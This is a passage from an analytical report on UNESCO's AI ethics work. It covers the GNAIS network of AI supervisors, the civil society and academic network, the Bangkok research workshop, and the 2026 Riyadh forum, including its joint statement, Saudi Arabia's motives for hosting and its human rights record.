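No full list of the network's members has turned up. The CNPD and SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI agency, are certainly members, since they co-chair the network, according to CNPD's *Announcement* (2026). SceneNow's *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Network of AI Supervisory Authorities* reports that SDAIA joined in Paris. The RDI is presumably a member too. Membership is open to institutions responsible for data protection, cybersecurity, digital governance and oversight of innovation, among others.

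GNAIS had few members in Africa at first. On 31 March 2026, nine months after the network's launch, UNESCO held an information session in Libreville to interest Gabon's authorities in joining. A UNESCO official there said Gabon would be the first French-speaking African country in the network, according to SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026), a university newsletter's account of the session.

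The network's tasks are to exchange practices and tools, train supervisors and help authorities cooperate across borders. None of these involves inspecting a company, imposing a fine or giving its members instructions, so GNAIS appears to have no powers of its own. Each authority has only the powers its national law gives it. The Reporter Asia's *UNESCO Taps Thailand to Host Global Summit Shaping AI Ethics* quotes Azoulay's hope that the network would lead to "effective and coherent" regulation, but members are free to ignore each other's advice.

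Exchanging experience could still be valuable. In *Pathways*, Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues that governments cannot supervise AI the way they supervise aircraft. Engineers can specify an aircraft's parts and trace the causes of a failure, whereas an AI system's behaviour emerges from its training and depends on where people use it. He therefore wants authorities to monitor systems continuously, keep libraries of past failures and corrections, and share early warnings with other countries. A new authority could start by putting someone in charge and building a library of cases, and leave real-time monitoring to countries with more capacity.

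GNAIS would be well suited to running a shared library of cases. It would be cheap, and small authorities would gain the most because they see few cases of their own. But members would have to be open about failures in their own countries, which would be difficult. The library would also benefit from the participation of authorities from the countries where the leading developers are based, but neither the US nor the Chinese government was represented in Bangkok.

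ACN Newswire also reports a more ambitious aim, global codes of conduct based on human rights, but no other account mentions it. No such code has turned up, nor have any joint guidelines or cases. Since Bangkok, GNAIS is known only to have chosen its co-chairs and recruited members. Some of its work may happen in closed sessions like the one on 24 June, which would be reasonable for regulators but would make the network hard to judge from outside.

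### The network of civil society and academia

UNESCO launched the second network, the Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy, also on 26 June. It is open to civil society organisations (CSOs), academic institutions and "other stakeholders", and UNESCO's AI ethics team handles admission. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, received its acceptance by email on 16 July 2025.

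The network aims to give these groups a larger part in AI governance through training, advocacy and the sharing of experience. Members help decide the details. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins UNESCO's Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics* names a coordination group of twelve, including people from Derechos Digitales in Chile, IT for Change in India and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy. Achim Rosemann, who was also behind the Observatory's planned directory of civil society groups and by then worked for UNESCO, coordinates the network.

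The network is less strict than the directory about independence from governments and industry. Its coordination group includes the secretary general of the French Digital Council, which advises the French government, and a board member of an Egyptian organisation that supports the IT industry. Both may be useful members, but a network that speaks for civil society should be clear about which other interests it represents.

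Globethics is a founding member. In Bangkok, its director, Fadi Daou, presented early results from a survey of civil society and university networks (Globethics, 2025). In the survey, the main obstacles to taking part in AI governance were a lack of technical expertise, limited awareness of opportunities or access to them, and too little money. Daou thought these obstacles did more than political resistance to keep such groups out.

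The network can help with the first two obstacles, but there is no sign that it has grants to give, and groups that cannot pay their staff will not get much out of advocacy training. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, said at the forum that many civil society groups had had funding problems since President Trump closed the US Agency for International Development.

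The network's own work since then is hard to trace, partly because its members are also active elsewhere. In early 2026 several groups, including IT for Change, invited contributions to a public repository on AI, culture and intellectual property. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation that took part, describes them as a subgroup within UNESCO's Observatory. This sounds like the network's work but may be separate. In July 2026, Latin American and Caribbean organisations published a joint position for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026). The network was created to encourage such interventions, but whether it had any part in this one is unknown.

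### The research workshop

IRCAI and UNESCO issued a call for papers with two tracks, one technical and one for law, policy and the social sciences. The organisers subsidised the authors' travel. Twelve of the 36 papers won awards, split evenly between joint first, second and third prizes and honourable mentions.

Most of the winning entries were practical. Nancy Kwangwa, a librarian at the Women's University in Africa, shared a first prize for a study of a programme that taught students and staff to use generative AI without plagiarising. Shi Hao Lee and Supheakmungkol Sarin presented a website that tracks AI policy in eleven Southeast Asian countries. A Thai team tested an app that reads electronic tags on pill bottles and reported 9.3% fewer missed doses in its pilot. Juan Manuel Martínez García, a Colombian philosopher, received an honourable mention for arguing that teams carrying out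 UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment should learn from admirable people in technology as well as follow rules.

Some prize-winners had ties to their subjects or to the organisers. Yomna Omran, who shared a first prize for presenting Egypt's approach to AI governance as a model for other countries, leads on AI governance at Egypt's communications ministry. João Pita Costa, who co-wrote a prize-winning paper on Brazil's AI observatory, is a researcher at IRCAI, which had helped to organise the call. It would be good to know who judged the papers, though his connection doesn't make the paper bad.

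UNESCO had published the proceedings by 28 January 2026. They contain abstracts of all 36 papers. The abstracts are useful for finding people who work on a subject, but most of the results can't be checked from them because they are too short.

### Did ministers adopt a text?

The ministerial session probably did not produce a declaration. The Reporter Asia describes Thailand's proposal for the AIGPC as the session's most significant outcome and mentions no declaration. ETDA and the closing press release don't mention one either, although Thailand would have had good reason to publicize it. This is not proof, because a short chair's summary could have gone unreported.

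*Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures* came from two side events on 23 and 24 June, organised by Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok and the BRIDGES Coalition, a sustainability network linked to UNESCO's social science programme. Eight people from the partner organisations drafted it, including Daou and Mel Sellick of Arizona State University. In *From Dialogue to Action*, Sellick (2025) calls it a "Statement from the Forum", which is misleading because governments did not adopt it and the first side event took place the day before the forum began.

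The BRIDGES Coalition's *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures* (2025) lists fourteen priorities. Some are familiar, such as training civil servants and giving communities a say over their data. More distinctive priorities include eliminating AI's net carbon, water and ecological footprint, and later using AI to help restore damaged ecosystems. The list also includes respect for indigenous knowledge, which reflects the participation of Buddhist scholars and indigenous leaders. None of the priorities has a deadline or a measure of success.

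The statement binds only the partners, and only loosely. They promised to explore how its ideas could improve the RAM, and to send UNESCO recommendations for a planned toolkit on "nature-positive" AI. Improving the RAM could matter because it already includes questions about whether governments consider AI's effects on land and water, and better environmental questions would reach every country that uses it. It is not known whether UNESCO has changed any questions as a result.

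## What did the Riyadh forum do, and what does its choice of host show?

The main known outcome of the Riyadh forum is a joint statement that Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and a Saudi research centre issued on 15 September 2026. They asked for closer international cooperation on AI and more help for developing countries, but apparently set no deadlines and committed no money. The choice of host suggests that working closely with UNESCO helps a country get the forum, and that a poor human rights record doesn't disqualify it.

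The forum ran from 14 to 17 September. Saudi Arabia was the first Arab country to host it, according to UNA's *UNESCO highlights innovation topics* (2026). UNA is the news service of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

Most of the coverage of the Riyadh forum comes from Saudi media, and some foreign outlets repeated reports from the state-run Saudi Press Agency. At the Kranj and Bangkok forums, at least one foreign newspaper reporter recorded unflattering details. No comparable report from Riyadh has turned up, so the accounts below are probably more favourable to the host than independent reporting would have been.

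### Who ran it

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) organised the forum. SDAIA's president is Abdullah Alghamdi, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the prime minister, chairs its board, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's announcement of the event. SDAIA both promotes AI and supervises it. It was due to run the kingdom's Global AI Summit, and it co-chairs the network of AI supervisors that UNESCO launched in Bangkok.

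The International Centre for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), which the Saudi cabinet established in Riyadh as a UNESCO Category 2 centre, was a partner. At the Kranj forum in February 2024, Alghamdi said its purposes were to support research, raise awareness of AI ethics, advise on policy and train people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President*. In the two weeks before the Kranj forum, ICAIRE had hosted two sessions with UNESCO, the Arab League and the Gulf Cooperation Council on the RAM, UNESCO's questionnaire for countries. In October 2025 it worked with SDAIA on an online session about deepfakes and misinformation during a UNESCO event, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia highlights ethical AI at UNESCO week* (2025).

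People registered for the forum through ICAIRE's website, and ICAIRE helped call for research papers. But it was not an independent third partner, because Alghamdi also chairs its board.

The organisers coordinated the event with the Saudi National Commission for Education, Culture and Science, though nothing suggests that the commission shaped the programme. UNESCO's members have such commissions to connect their ministries with the organisation. The culture minister, Prince Bader bin Abdullah bin Farhan, chairs the Saudi one. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia's Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*, he describes it as keen to support projects that strengthen the kingdom's presence in international organisations.

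How Saudi Arabia came to host the forum is only a little clearer than how earlier hosts did. UNA's *UNESCO selects Saudi Arabia to host the fourth edition* says UNESCO chose the kingdom, but doesn't mention other candidates or criteria. UNA's other report says the partnership between UNESCO and Saudi Arabia helped bring the forum to Riyadh. Slovenia may have benefited from a similar tie to UNESCO.

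### How many people came

Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) describes an audience of officials, technology companies, experts and researchers. The Chinese agency's longer Arabic report, which relies on the Saudi Press Agency, lists 1,200 participants, over 100 speakers and more than 30 sessions and workshops. Xinhua published these figures just after the opening ceremony, so they are probably registrations or expectations rather than a final count. The most reliable headcount for Bangkok is also 1,200.

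The advance publicity was much grander. According to the headline of a preview in the business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, *194 دولة تجتمع في الرياض لتحويل مبادئ الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سياسات* (2026), 194 countries, as many as UNESCO has members, were meeting in Riyadh to turn AI principles into policies. The number of senior guests is a better guide to attendance. More than 60 ministers and "international representatives" attended, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026).

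Some of those 60 presumably represented organisations, so perhaps less than a third of UNESCO's member governments sent anyone at that level. Other countries may have sent more junior officials. The figure can't be compared with the 35 ministers in Bangkok, because it doesn't separate ministers from everyone else.

### What the speakers said

The first day, Monday 14 September, included a research workshop. The opening ceremony was the next day, as Hassan (2026) reported in *'Turn shared principles into action,' Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*.

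Alghamdi said the rapid development of advanced AI was causing concern, and that the right response was to build on UNESCO's principles. He said countries would need workable policies, tools for managing risk, and institutions able to apply both. He also wanted each country to adapt common principles to its own priorities and culture.

Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's Deputy Director-General, said that AI was advancing at unprecedented speed "while governance struggles to keep pace". She thanked Saudi Arabia, asked for fairer participation in governing AI, and called for better use of women's talents in the field. UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, had welcomed Saudi Arabia's efforts on ethical AI before the forum. He said in Al Riyadh Daily's *UNESCO Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia* that governments were increasingly turning the Recommendation into policies, strategies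 and institutions.

Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), was the most specific about what could go wrong. He spoke of growing concern about AI safety and oversight of AI's increasing capabilities. He also mentioned the future of jobs and the effects of data centres on energy, water and the environment. These questions are hard for the forum to address because it works mainly through national questionnaires. A ministry can use the RAM to learn that it has no body in charge of AI, but not to find out whether a particular frontier model is safe.

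### The joint statement

Alghamdi and Regnér co-chaired a closed meeting of ministers later described as the source of the statement. The fullest account of the text is allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), a Senegalese press agency report based on the Saudi Press Agency. The main points are:

- Countries should cooperate so that AI contributes to human wellbeing, sustainable development and the common good.
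- They should keep using the Recommendation as their common framework.
- UNESCO should give its members more support in writing national AI strategies, and allow for differences in their circumstances, capacities, cultures and languages.
- Developing countries, particularly in Africa, need special attention, and the gaps in access to AI skills and infrastructure should shrink.
- Governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society should work together on problems that cross borders.

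Press accounts leave it unclear whether governments adopted the Riyadh statement. allAfrica describes a "déclaration" adopted at the end of the ministerial session, which suggests that the ministers agreed to it. Asharq Al-Awsat describes a statement issued after the meeting by Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE. Both outlets name these three as the issuers, and only Saudi Arabia is a government. Unless a list of endorsing countries appears, it is safer to treat the document as a joint statement that the hosts and the convenor issued after discussing it with ministers.

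The difference matters because ministers who adopt a text can at least be asked about it at the next forum. allAfrica also lists the president of SDAIA and the chairman of ICAIRE as separate co-chairs, but Alghamdi holds both posts. He therefore chairs the board of ICAIRE, one of the three issuers, and represented Saudi Arabia, another issuer, at the meeting.

The statement does not appear to bind anyone. Its most practical request is for more support from UNESCO, but UNESCO was about to lose the American share of its budget at the end of the year, so it would need new money or cuts elsewhere to do more. allAfrica reports no pledge from Saudi Arabia or anyone else. The passage on infrastructure is closer to what Fadi Daou of Globethics had asked for at Kranj, but he wanted investment funds. The reported text contains no targets, so it would be hard to tell whether any government had acted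 on the statement since.

No report has been found of a closing session, or of a new network or assessment tool like those from earlier forums, though some outcomes may have gone unreported in English. Arab News' *Companies, tech specialists, and global hackathon winners at Riyadh UNESCO forum* (2026) shows that the event also included a showcase, though a hackathon prize doesn't count as a policy outcome.

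Two other texts with similar names are easy to confuse with the statement. Saudi Arabia announced a "Riyadh Declaration" on AI in December 2024 at the Internet Governance Forum, a separate UN meeting, according to its communications ministry's *Saudi Arabia Announces Riyadh Declaration for Inclusive, Innovative and Impactful AI* (2024). The other text is the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World, which SDAIA agreed to promote with ICESCO, an educational and cultural organisation of 53 mostly Muslim countries, according to Zawya.

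### The workshop on the Recommendation's first five years

The research workshop was the part of the programme meant to review the Recommendation, which was almost five years old. UNESCO, ICAIRE and IRCAI, the Slovenian centre, published the workshop's call in June 2026. IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026) invites researchers to critically examine how countries have put the Recommendation into practice, including through the RAM and the Ethical Impact Assessment. Other suggested topics were whether the Recommendation's policy areas still fit the technology and how well international cooperation on AI works. The organisers named generative AI, AI agents and geopolitical rivalry among the changes since 2021.

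Researchers had less than four weeks, from 23 June to 18 July, to submit a single abstract of up to 1,000 words or propose a panel of three or four speakers. The organisers promised peer review and preferred work that used evidence and crossed disciplines. The best papers would be offered publication in a journal on AI and sustainable development. The call doesn't mention help with travel, which the organisers had provided for authors in Bangkok. If there was none, it would have been harder for researchers to attend from poorer countries, which UNESCO most wants to help.

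UNESCO was right to ask for criticism of its own tools, but this was not an independent review. UNESCO wrote the Recommendation and both tools, and the two other organisers work under its auspices. One of the two editors, Davor Orlič, is IRCAI's chief operating officer, and the other, James Wright, has done work aligned with UNESCO's. Researchers also chose their own topics, so their collected abstracts can include useful case studies without showing how many countries have carried out a given provision.

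The organisers planned to publish the extended abstracts by 31 October 2026, less than seven weeks after the workshop. The Bangkok proceedings took about seven months to appear.

### What Saudi Arabia wanted

Saudi Arabia had named 2026 its Year of Artificial Intelligence, and Alghamdi linked the forum to it in his speech. Prince Bader was more open about the benefits to the kingdom. He said hosting reflected its advanced international position, would help make it a global hub for cooperation on data and AI, and served Vision 2030, the national plan for economic and social change. The day after the forum closed, Arab News published an article to the same effect, *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing* (Hassan, 2026), in which an ICAIRE adviser, Jawaher Al-Oufaisan, appears.

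Thailand had similar hopes for its reputation when it hosted the forum in Bangkok, so Saudi Arabia's use of the forum is not unusual. But Saudi Arabia has gone further than Thailand in trying to write international texts about AI. The 2024 declaration, the charter and the joint statement all came out of Riyadh or carry its name.

The kingdom has also consistently held that such texts should allow for cultural differences. Okaz reported that the Saudi representative, speaking for the Arab Group at the UN General Assembly, supported ethical frameworks that protect privacy and human rights "while taking into account" cultural particularities and social values. Alghamdi's speech in Riyadh and the joint statement also allowed for national and cultural differences.

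Some of this is sensible. At Kranj, Alghamdi had argued for AI models that work well in Arabic, and a country with few specialists needs a different plan from one with many. It is more worrying when applied to rights, because a government could accept a principle such as freedom of expression, then cite local values to ignore it whenever it was inconvenient.

The forum was originally meant to coincide with a much larger event, SDAIA's fourth Global AI Summit, scheduled for 15–17 September under the crown prince's patronage. By 8 August SDAIA had moved the summit to 2027, according to Middle East AI News' *SDAIA moves Global AI Summit to 2027* (2026). MENA Startup Digest's *SDAIA Reschedules Fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* gives the new dates as 7–9 September and attributes the move to a request from the summit's international partners for more time to consult on the programme.

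Security may have been another reason, since there were attacks on Saudi Arabia that September. This is a guess, and the forum still went ahead in the same week. The forum probably lost some visitors because of the change, particularly company executives who might have come to Riyadh for both.

### The national measures

Alghamdi used the opening ceremony to list what Saudi Arabia had done at home:

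- **2021:** a personal data protection law
- **2022:** a set of AI ethics principles, which he described as consistent with the Recommendation
- **2026:** a national framework for managing AI risks, and AI ethics labels

He also said that over a million people had learned the basics of AI through SAMAI, a national programme, that the kingdom had accredited more than 12,000 specialists, and that 260,000 students had entered a national programming and AI olympiad. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that on the first day he had mentioned more than 40 academic programmes launched since January. The paper lists the seven ethics principles as fairness, security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability, transparency and accountability.

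The risk framework may be the most important of these measures, because it could require someone to act before a system goes into use. It is unclear from the reports from the forum whether the framework is compulsory, whether it covers government systems, or who checks the results. The same questions apply to the labels, whose value depends on the quality of the test for getting one. The training figures are impressive for a country of Saudi Arabia's size, but they measure how many people know about AI, not how responsibly people use it.

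SDAIA promotes AI and the head of government chairs its board, so it would be an odd choice to carry out the external review of government systems that the Recommendation calls for. The review would be more convincing if a regulator more independent of the government did it, and publishing the assessments would also help.

### The host's human rights record

Before Saudi Arabia hosted the Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, Amnesty International and other groups called on the authorities to free people jailed for what they had written online. Their concerns are also relevant to a forum on AI ethics, because AI makes it much easier to search through what people write and find critics.

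The Recommendation rules out mass surveillance and any use of AI that would violate the state's human rights obligations. Imprisoning someone for a post violates free expression whether or not AI was involved, so such cases don't by themselves show that Saudi Arabia has broken the provisions on AI. But they make it more important to know how the state uses AI for policing and monitoring, and none of the measures Alghamdi listed shows how it does. The data protection law is the most relevant, but it protects against surveillance only as far as it restrains the security services.

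There is a reasonable case for holding the forum in such a country. The Recommendation is voluntary, and UNESCO can persuade only the governments it talks to. If it worked only with governments that already had good records, it would have the least influence where people most need protection. Hosting also led Saudi Arabia to say publicly that its principles match the Recommendation, a statement critics can cite.

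That case would be stronger if UNESCO had got more in return. The ministers met behind closed doors. In the remarks that Al Riyadh Daily published, El-Enany praised the kingdom's work on ethical AI and did not mention its human rights record. UNESCO could ask every future host to publish an Ethical Impact Assessment of one of its government's AI systems before the forum opens, preferably one that the police or a welfare agency uses. This would cost little and be as useful in Slovenia or Thailand as in Saudi Arabia.
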